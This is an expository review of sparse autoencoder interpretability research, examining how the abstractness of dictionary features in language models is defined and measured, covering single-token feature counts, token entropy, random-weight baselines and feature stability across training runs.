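# Measuring How Abstract a Dictionary Feature Is

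## What a dictionary feature is and what makes one abstract

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a language model into a large dictionary of simpler parts, called features. Some features respond to a single word, while others seem to respond to an idea, whatever words or language express it. Researchers usually call the second kind more abstract, and several groups have proposed ways to measure the difference. Whether these measures allow a fair comparison between two layers, models or dictionaries depends on what a feature is and which of several meanings "abstract" has.

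### From an activation to a few features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or sometimes fragments of a single character. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running vector at each position. In the lower layers this vector holds little beyond the identity of the current token, but in higher layers it can also hold a good deal about the earlier text. An activation is the model's internal numbers at one token and one layer, taken from the residual stream or from inside an MLP.

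The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the interference this causes. A readout along one direction also picks up every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. The interference stays manageable if only a few features are active at a time.

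Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on that assumption. An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes an activation value for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from those values. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the value of feature $i$ on an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

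where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its value, plus a constant vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|.$$

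The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every value and lengthening every direction to compensate.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (1.2, 1.6)$, and a dictionary has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder has weights $(1, -1)$, $(-1.5, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with biases 0, 0 and −0.1, and $\mathbf{b}$ is zero. The encoder's sums are −0.4, −0.2 and 1.9, so after the ReLU only the feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ is active. The decoder returns $(1.14, 1.52)$, a squared error of 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20. The other two features, at values 1.2 and 1.6, would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the loss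 would be higher because their penalty would be 0.28.

Let $(1, 0)$ stand for the word "the" and $(0, 1)$ for mathematical prose. The combined feature is "the, in mathematical prose", and training favors learning it when the dictionary has room for a third entry.

Some papers call a feature a latent. Dictionary size is the number of features, and sparsity, or L0, is the average number of features active on one token. In the design above, the penalty $\lambda$ controls L0 only indirectly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty and have the encoder keep the $k$ largest values and zero the rest, which sets L0 directly. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually start with its top activations, the passages on which it activates most strongly.

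### How the question arose

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features. Many of the features were specific to one kind of text, such as DNA sequences or base64 (an encoding of data as letters and digits), and many were specific to a single token in one kind of text. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" more likely to come next, and a narrower one for "the" in machine-learning text did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

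They also found that features divide as the dictionary grows, which they called feature splitting. A dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, a dictionary with 4,096 had three, and a dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

Eight months later Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model at the time. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. They called the features "highly abstract", by which they meant that the features were multilingual, were multimodal (firing on images as well as text) and responded to both concrete instances and general discussion of an idea. For example, one feature responds to code with a security hole and to prose about security holes.

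The model, the depth, the site within the model and the dictionary size all changed between the two papers, so comparing them cannot show which change accounts for the apparent step from words to ideas. Templeton and colleagues also picked the middle layer because they expected abstract features there, and chose their opening examples for having straightforward interpretations, not as a representative sample. Their dictionaries also contain features for bits of code syntax and for positions in a list.

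### Four things "abstract" can mean

People sometimes call a feature abstract because it responds to many different words. A clear example is the one-layer model's feature for Arabic script, which fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Text in that script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. These tokens vary widely but share an alphabet, so the feature would have nothing to respond to if someone translated the text into English.

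The usual way to put a number on "many different" is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, because one can mostly guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0. For a feature, let the outcomes be the tokens of the vocabulary and let $p_i$ be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$. A feature that fires only on "bridge" then has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. The formula works just as well with languages, or positions in the text, as the outcomes.

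Entropy measures how varied the inputs are, but not whether they have anything in common. The neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean would have high entropy, though nobody would call it abstract.

"Abstract" can also mean that a feature stays active when the wording or the language changes. The standard example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after removing any English in parentheses. In every example, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images. This is good but narrow evidence about language. A proper name has roughly one equivalent per language, so a feature that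 only detected a list of spellings would also pass the text test, though it would probably not fire on the pictures.

A feature for errors in code is stronger evidence of abstraction, at least across programming languages. It fires on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt.

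A feature may also depend on wide context. Another Sonnet feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on the name "bar" if earlier code defines "bar" as returning x + y, but not if the function returns x * y. It also fires if "bar" merely calls another function that adds. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) treats this reliance on earlier text as a correlate of abstraction. That seems right, since a feature can depend on context without responding to a variety of words. "The, in mathematical prose", for example, depends on its surroundings but responds mainly to one word. Features also differ in how much context they need. One from the one-layer model, which predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", needs only the few characters before it.

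Finally, a feature may cover a broad category. Sonnet's transit infrastructure feature fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) define the relation between broader and narrower concepts for SAEs trained on images. Tennis ranks above tennis racket because a tennis racket in the picture implies tennis, but not the reverse. They count a feature as more abstract when the inputs that activate it are less similar to one another. This measure has the same weakness as entropy, since it would also rate a feature that fired on unrelated pictures as abstract.

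Breadth is different from indifference to language. The Golden Gate Bridge feature works across languages and images, but at full strength it covers only one bridge. Breadth also depends on the size of the dictionary. A "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one, all trained on the same layer of the same model. If abstract means broad, enlarging the dictionary made its San Francisco features less abstract.

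### Abstract subjects and easy explanations

Whether a feature is abstract in this sense is a separate question from whether its subject is abstract. In psychology, an abstract concept is one with no single thing that the senses can pick out. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives justice, theory and availability as examples. A feature that fired only on the token "justice" would have an abstract subject but be tied entirely to one word. The Golden Gate Bridge is a concrete subject, but a feature for it could respond to many wordings. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for features tied to abstract concepts in two of Google's Gemma 3 models, and found some that track how strongly people connect words with the senses or with social life. Those findings describe what the features are about, but not how many wordings they respond to or how much context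 they need.

A feature that is simple to explain is also easy to mistake for an abstract one. Researchers measure ease of explanation with an auto-interpretability score, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a typical method. GPT-4 is given five of the 20 text fragments on which the feature fires most strongly, with the activation at each token rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses that explanation to predict the activation at every token in five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

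That method is called simulation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines two other common methods that take less compute, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model is given the explanation and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are right. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses a form of detection with 14 passages per feature, ten of them random.

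These scores are less reliable than their wide use suggests. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of corpus, sample, explaining model and phrasing together changed scores more than the type of SAE did. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, to test a rule that ignores the explanation and only counts marked tokens. When given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had the explanation. Chen shows that the level of a score is weak evidence about the explanation, but does not show that published rankings are wrong.

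Even a perfectly reliable score would not measure how abstract a feature is. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" gets a high score, although it leaves out the context on which the feature depends. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem with fuzzing, where an explanation that names the right tokens but misses the context can still do well. A feature for one word is about the easiest kind to explain, and it may reflect nothing the model learned. When Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the result, they got many features that each fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". They could interpret these features at a glance, but they found no explanation that made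 much sense for the rest.

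## The share of features that respond to a single token

A single-token feature is one whose activation depends almost entirely on the token the model is currently reading. Both trained and shuffled models have such features, but estimates of how many vary widely. For the same layer of the same dictionary, one research group found a single such feature, while another found that about three-quarters of the features can activate on a lone token. Most of that gap comes from the groups' different definitions.

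The high figure comes from *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), first presented at a workshop in 2024. Dooms and Wilhelm wanted to explain why so many SAE features respond to individual tokens, and to prevent this.

### Why the current token dominates

Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the current token's own vector can survive into the later layers. To see how much of the token survives, Dooms and Wilhelm gave a model one token by itself, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and recorded the activation. They did this for every token in the vocabulary. They then took the activation at the last token of about 38,000 prompts and compared it with the single-token activations, using cosine similarity:

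$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The similarity was high in every model and layer tested. That alone is weak evidence, because all the activations in a layer may share a large common component. Ranking the single-token activations for the whole vocabulary by similarity gives stronger evidence. In over 20% of prompts, the closest one was for the prompt's own last token, or for a near-copy with different capitals or spacing. This was true even for Google's Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

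The earlier text still affects the model's predictions. In their forum post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm note that an activation computed from only the last few tokens is close, as a vector, to the one computed from the full context, but predicts the next word less well. So context can change the prediction a lot while changing the vector only slightly. Training an SAE on squared error mostly rewards it for reconstructing the large part of the vector that comes from the token itself.

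Dooms and Wilhelm hypothesize that the training data increase the share of single-token features. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, about 2,000 short sequences are over a million times more common than an arbitrary one. The SAE reconstructs common tokens more accurately than rare ones and uses fewer features to do it, which looks like memorization.

### One token at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm tested RES-JB, a dictionary trained on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, by the dictionary's maker, jbloom, describes a set of 12 dictionaries for the residual stream, each with about 25,000 features (32 for every dimension of the activation). Dooms and Wilhelm used the one for layer 8. They ran each token by itself through the model and recorded which features activated.

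Of the features, 76% responded to at least one single token, and the other 24%, nearly 6,000 features, responded to none. The forum post describes the 24% as features that respond to no short sequence, but its footnote, like the paper, applies the 76% figure to single tokens. The features that stayed off for all of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens must fall within that 24%, and may be only part of it.

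The 76% can include features that activate on a lone token but respond mostly to other input, so it should not be read as the share of single-token features. Dooms and Wilhelm checked how well the lone-token results predicted which tokens activate each feature in longer text. Among the features in the 76%, the strongest lone token matched for 39% and at least one lone token matched for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. They estimate that 35% to 45% of features reconstruct common single tokens.

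They also went through the first 21 features by hand. Nine stood for one token, such as "told" or "With", and four more stood for a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

### A lookup table for tokens

Their remedy is to give the SAE a table with one vector per token. The decoder adds the current token's vector to its output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{lookup}}(t) + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

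where $t$ is the current token. The table starts out as a scaled copy of the single-token activations, and training then adjusts it. The encoder's formula does not change. Since the table carries no sparsity penalty, a feature that only reconstructs one token no longer earns its place.

In the two-number example from the previous section, the encoding of (1.2, 1.6) with the lowest loss used a single feature for "the, in mathematical prose". Suppose the table already supplies (1.2, 0) for "the". A feature for mathematical prose alone can then reconstruct the remaining (0, 1.6) exactly, with a loss of 0.16. The combined feature points in the wrong direction for this remainder, so its loss is above 1 whatever value it takes. Dooms and Wilhelm expect their method to produce fewer features like "the, in mathematical prose", but they had not studied this.

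A commenter on the forum suggested subtracting the token vector before the encoder as well. The authors had earlier tried removing token information from the encoder, which made features harder to interpret. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally activates on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", given the right words before each. Without information about the current token, such features tended not to activate directly.

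The table improved reconstruction. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with a table matched ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times sooner. In Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model, Dooms and Wilhelm replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured the increase in prediction loss. The table reduced this increase from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20, although they had stopped training those SAEs early.

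The comparison is not quite like-for-like, because GPT-2's table holds about 50,000 vectors, four times as many as the 12,288 features in the dictionary beside it. The same commenter proposed a test against an ordinary SAE with an equal number of extra features, but the authors had not run it. Their closest result was that a tokenized SAE with 8 features per dimension beat an ordinary one with 64, though the larger SAE was still improving slightly faster when training stopped.

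Single tokens activated fewer than 5% of the features in every tokenized SAE from the layer 8 comparison, compared with 76% in RES-JB. Dead features, which never activate on any input, may explain some of this gap. They made up 10% to 50% of the tokenized dictionaries for layers 5 to 10, which is too few to explain all of it.

Dooms and Wilhelm then scored 20 features from each of five dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. On a complexity scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for SAEs that keep the $k$ largest values, and from 1.1 to 2.9 for the standard design. RES-JB, which has no table, scored 2.5, so part of the gain comes from how simple the features in their baselines were. Dooms and Wilhelm urge caution about such small samples.

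A feature can also be more complex without being more abstract. The first 25 features of one tokenized dictionary include features for the second token of a word, pairs like "shown that" and "found that", and numbers followed by "feet" or "meters". Only one, for movie storylines, is categorized as responding to an overall theme. The table seems to have moved many features from one token to combinations of two or three, which are still not abstract.

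### Two figures that are easy to confuse

A commenter also asked whether the authors had trained an ordinary SAE with about as many features as a tokenized SAE has, counting its lookup table. The authors replied that in a baseline with 64 features per dimension, about 25% of the features had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.9 with vectors from the lookup table, compared with up to 66% in smaller baselines. This criterion is loose because closely related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" usually have a similarity of 0.5 to 0.8 in GPT-2, and a feature that covers several such tokens can still reach 0.4.

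This 25% measures nearly the opposite of the earlier 24%. It is the share of features whose stored vectors resemble a token's, which can be found without running any text. The 24% is the share of features that no token activates when the model is run. The two figures also describe different dictionaries, one with 64 features per dimension and one with 32.

The fall from 66% to 25% also doesn't establish that larger dictionaries are less token-specific. The smaller baselines had fewer dead features, and the reply gives no share for live features alone. The number of token-like features may well have grown. If the 66% belongs to the smallest baseline, with about 3,000 features, the count rose from roughly 2,000 to 12,000. In a separate series of GPT-2 dictionaries, Dooms and Wilhelm counted how many tokens, each presented alone, raised each feature's activation above 5. Fewer tokens did so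 in larger dictionaries, which suggests that features were becoming more specific to particular tokens.

### One feature under three definitions

Instead of feeding in tokens one at a time, in isolation, one can run ordinary text and check whether most of a feature's activation falls on one token or a short list of tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) rank tokens by a feature's average activation on each to find which tokens activate the features that supposedly track reasoning.

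In ordinary text, a hypothetical feature for court reporting has 40% of its activation on "court", 25% on "judge" and 15% on "ruling", with the remaining 20% spread over hundreds of other words. The word "court" alone activates it to a value of 6, so it passes the isolation test with a threshold of 5. It fails the one-token definition because 40% is less than half, but it passes the short-list definition because three words hold 80% of the activation. If a larger dictionary split it into separate features for "court", "judge" and "ruling", each could pass all three tests, and the share of single-token features would rise without any change in the model.

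The isolation test may exclude some features that fire on only one token, so it is not simply the loosest of the three. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes features that fire only on apostrophes. One responds more strongly to the apostrophe in "I'll" and "we'll", and another to the one in "don't" and "won't". An apostrophe with nothing before it might not activate either feature.

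The share also depends on how many tokens a feature may respond to and still be counted. Gao and colleagues computed an effective number of tokens for each feature, which equals $k$ if the feature activates equally on $k$ tokens. About a quarter of the features formed a cluster in which this number was always below 100. The forum post cites that cluster as support, but a feature that covers 80 tokens would fall within it and is not a single-token feature.

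Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use a strict test with three conditions, based on a feature's 20 top activating tokens. One word, including its inflected forms, must account for at least 60% of those tokens. The highest activation must exceed the next by at least 30% of the highest. The token must also be a complete word. In the 12 RES-JB dictionaries, 364 features qualify, or 0.12% of all 294,912. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the total for 12 layers by the number of features in a single layer. Of the 364, 331 are in layer 0, where activations contain little or no context yet, and one is in layer 8, the layer where Dooms and Wilhelm got 76%. Dropping the complete-word condition raises the count to 4,227, and loosening the other two thresholds raises it further, to 7,171.

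Two of these conditions also tend to conflict. One word must fill most of the 20 places, so the second-highest value usually belongs to the same word as the highest, but it must also be much lower. A feature that fired equally strongly at every occurrence of "bridge" would therefore fail.

For other models, Cho and colleagues also select features by comparing their directions with the model's token vectors. They accept a feature only if its best match stands out more than those of 99% of the features in that layer, so the share can never exceed 1%. In six of eight equally large dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the share was between 0.92% and 0.99%. Cho and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the type of SAE matters little there, but the 1% limit alone could produce it.

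### When one word carries a meaning

Many tokens are whole words, and a feature that responds to a word may be responding to its meaning. This is an objection to Dooms and Wilhelm's description of single-token features as uninteresting. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) gives some evidence for it. Its SAEs, one for each attention head, were trained only on prompts that implied a class of animal without naming it, yet the class word alone activated many of the same features. Of the 32 features that responded most strongly to "fish", 23 were also among the 32 most frequent in the prompts about fish. For "mammals", the overlap was 15. Some of these features may activate on almost any prompt. The rest respond to descriptions as well as to the word, so they are not strictly single-token features, but the isolation test would count them as such.

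A feature that fires on only one token may still depend on the sentence around it, because the same token can have different meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) compares the most active feature across pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" for astronauts and "space" between teeth. Every word chosen is one token in GPT-2 small. When the word's meaning differed between the two sentences, the most active feature differed more often in deeper layers.

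When the token is a whole word, the lookup table already holds whatever the model associates with that word alone, so a researcher learns no more about the passage from a feature that repeats those associations than from the word itself. Such a feature may well be useful to the model. When Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features, the model's score for the token fell significantly in 178 of 208 layer-by-layer tests. Even so, a feature that fires on "fish" but not on a description of a trout is still tied to one wording.

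That reply does not cover "space", because the table adds the same vector for every meaning of the word. A feature for only one of the meanings has to depend on context, so the token alone does not explain when it fires. The one-token and short-list definitions would still count it, because they depend only on the tokens where a feature fires, not on the occurrences of those tokens where it stays off.

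## Token entropy in trained and randomly initialised models

Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over the vocabulary. Unlike a count of single-token features, it doesn't depend on a cutoff. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), token entropy separated trained models from randomly initialised ones where the usual scores often did not. But high entropy doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is abstract, because activating on unrelated tokens also raises it.

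### From activations to a number

The calculation starts from a feature's top activations. Each position $t$ in those passages has an activation $a_t$ and a token ID $v_t$, the token's number in the vocabulary. Adding up the activation for each token ID and dividing by the total gives the share $p_v$ of each token, and token entropy is the entropy of these shares:

$$p_v = \frac{\sum_{t:\,v_t = v} a_t}{\sum_t a_t}.$$

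Suppose a feature's activations add up to 45 on "dog" and 5 on "dogs". The two tokens' shares of the total are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. A feature that fires equally on eight synonyms, such as "dog", "hound" and "mutt", has an entropy of 3 bits. A feature that fires equally on 64 tokens with nothing in common has an entropy of 6 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is about 1.4, 8 and 64 for these three features.

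Token entropy, like the one-token and short-list definitions, ignores context. One feature from layer 8 of a Pythia model fires mainly on "Development". In all three passages that Heap and colleagues print, the full phrase is "Economic Development", but the feature's entropy would be about the same if it fired on every "Development".

Token entropy concerns the tokens a feature responds to, unlike the entropy in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which concerns the output tokens a feature promotes.

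### What random weights already produce

Heap and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's apparent success comes from what the model has learned. If a network with random weights yields features that are just as easy to explain, an easy explanation isn't evidence that a feature reflects learning. This comparison, the random-weight baseline, goes back to the shuffled one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, and Heap and colleagues extended it to many layers and a wide range of model sizes.

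The study used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each. The first was the ordinary trained model. The second was fully randomized, with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. The third was partly randomized and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The fourth, the step-0 version, had the weights that Pythia started with before training. The fifth was a noise control that kept all the trained weights but got a new random vector at every position, so "dog" had a different vector each time it occurred.

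They trained SAEs on the residual stream, at every fourth layer in the largest model and more densely in smaller ones. Each SAE had 64 features for every dimension of the activation, which gave 32,768 features for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest, and kept 32 features active per token. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation for each, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The score is the chance that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

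The random versions scored far closer to the trained model than to the noise control, which stayed near 0.5. The result held in smaller checks with ten times as much training data, and with dictionaries from 16 to 128 features per dimension. For the 1-billion-parameter model, a dictionary with only 2 features per dimension and 4 active at a time got similar scores, but reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

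The examples help explain the high scores. Heap and colleagues print nine features from the three random versions, and each fires on a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", in all of its passages. Two of the features fire on words that share only a string of letters. One fires on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, and the other fires on "Stark" in Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

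An explanation can score highly even when it is wrong. For one feature of the partly randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model, the five printed passages contain "undaunted" (twice), "vaunted", "headhunted" and "Haunted". The explanation, which is about the token "ol", scored 0.926.

Why would random weights give such tidy features at all? Part of the answer is simple algebra. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

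$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The multiplication changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ active, so an SAE has much the same structure to find afterwards. A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. SAEs usually needed fewer active features to reconstruct the outputs than the inputs, which suggests that random layers may add sparse structure as well as preserve it. They leave open which effect matters more in a full transformer. In the noise control, "dog" has no fixed vector, so there is no token structure to preserve.

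In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, but kept part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. So high scores can appear without a trained model and also without a fully trained dictionary. Token entropy was not among the four measures they compared, so whether it would distinguish the restricted dictionaries from fully trained ones is an open question.

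### The trend with depth

Token entropy did separate the versions of Pythia. It rose with depth in the trained models. In the random versions it was generally lower and did not rise, and in the noise control it was high at every layer. Heap and colleagues expected the rise in the trained models because they thought later layers would have more abstract features that resemble token embeddings less. They call the analysis preliminary and say that entropy is not a direct measure of "abstractness".

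For the 6.9-billion-parameter model they also print individual features, two drawn at random from every fourth layer, with an entropy and a fuzzing score for each. Averaging these gives a rough picture:

| Version | Layers | Features | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0–8 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Trained | 12–16 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Trained | 20–28 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
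| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0–8 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 12–16 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0–28 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The entropies are evidently not in bits, because even the noise control stays below 1, so only their order means much. The samples are also tiny, but the averages fit the published trend. That trend becomes hard to interpret in the last layers of the trained model, where the features have about the same entropy as those of the noise control and their explanations score worse than in earlier layers. Entropy would rise if the features became more abstract or less coherent, and a loss of coherence would also explain the lower scores.

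The noise control is the clearest evidence for this worry. Its activations carry no information about which word is present, so its features fire on words as varied as the text itself. One of these features has the explanation "a variety of parts of speech, including prepositions, articles, adjectives, nouns".

### Entropy plotted against explanations

Heap and colleagues plotted each feature of the 6.9-billion-parameter model by its entropy and its fuzzing score to tell the two readings apart. Features from the noise control clustered at high entropy and low scores. In the random versions, the more tokens a feature responded to, the lower its explanation scored. The trained model showed a weaker form of this trend, but it also had features with both high entropy and high scores, which respond to many tokens but still fit a short description.

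This is better evidence of abstraction than the rise in average entropy, because an incoherent feature should not get a good explanation. But Heap and colleagues do not say how many features had both high entropy and a high explanation score. Of the 16 features they print from the trained model, three have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.85. One fires on house numbers in European addresses. Another fires on the first piece of a surname, such as "Dun" in Lena Dunham. The third relates to funerals and comes closest to an idea, but most of its passages contain the word "funeral". All three generalize in some way, and two seem to depend on the surrounding words, but none clearly responds to one meaning in many wordings.

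The faults of fuzzing also affect the plot. A language model that can predict the answers from the number of marked tokens, as Chen's rule did, might give a good score to a feature that only looks coherent.

One could instead measure whether a feature's tokens are alike in meaning. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) tried this for individual neurons, with a measure they call semantic entropy. They take the tokens that strongly activate a neuron and compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair. They then sort the similarities into 1,000 bins and take the entropy of the histogram, with more weight on common tokens. They read a low value as a sign that the tokens are related.

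That reading has a flaw, because the entropy of the histogram is low whenever the similarities are about equal, whether they are high or near zero. Eight unrelated tokens with similarities close to zero could get a lower value than eight synonyms with similarities from 0.3 to 0.8. The average similarity would come closer to what Takahashi and colleagues wanted to measure. Like the entropy, though, it is computed only from the tokens, so it would still miss the house numbers' dependence on an address.

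### Features that come back and features that do not

Heap and colleagues drew most of their features from a single training run per dictionary, and two runs on the same activations can learn rather different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared features that reappear across runs with features that do not. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. All the runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values.

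A feature in one dictionary counted as stable if at least 95% of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and as unstable if at most 5% did. Roughly half the features were stable and a tenth unstable. Removing a batch of stable features damaged the reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

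Gerasimov and colleagues then computed token entropy differently. They used every firing on held-out text instead of the top activations, counted each firing once regardless of strength, and took natural logarithms.

High token entropy does not reliably mark meaningful features, because it does not cleanly separate stable features from unstable ones. Unstable features had lower entropy overall, but both groups split into a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy one. Stable features ranged from single words and close synonyms at the low end to ideas with many wordings at the high end, while unstable features ranged from punctuation and formatting to fragments of words.

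A feature that tracks word fragments can also have high token entropy. For example, a feature for words that begin with "wr" can fire on many different tokens, and it is easy to explain. It could therefore appear in the promising corner of Heap and colleagues' plot, where entropy and fuzzing scores are both high, even though it tracks only spelling.

The written explanations separated the groups better than entropy did. Among features whose explanations passed a quality threshold, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5, given only the explanations, sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

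When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but explanations could still score well. This supports the main point of Heap and colleagues with a different model and scoring method. Stability does not measure abstraction, however, because a feature for a single common word can be perfectly stable.

Instability limits what one can conclude from individual examples. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, 6.2% of features were unstable in a dictionary of 16,384 features, but 46.8% were unstable in one of 65,536. Heap and colleagues' dictionaries for that model had 49,152 features, so some of the features they sampled might not exist in another run. Averages over a layer are probably safer, and Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with five different seeds for the smallest Pythia model.

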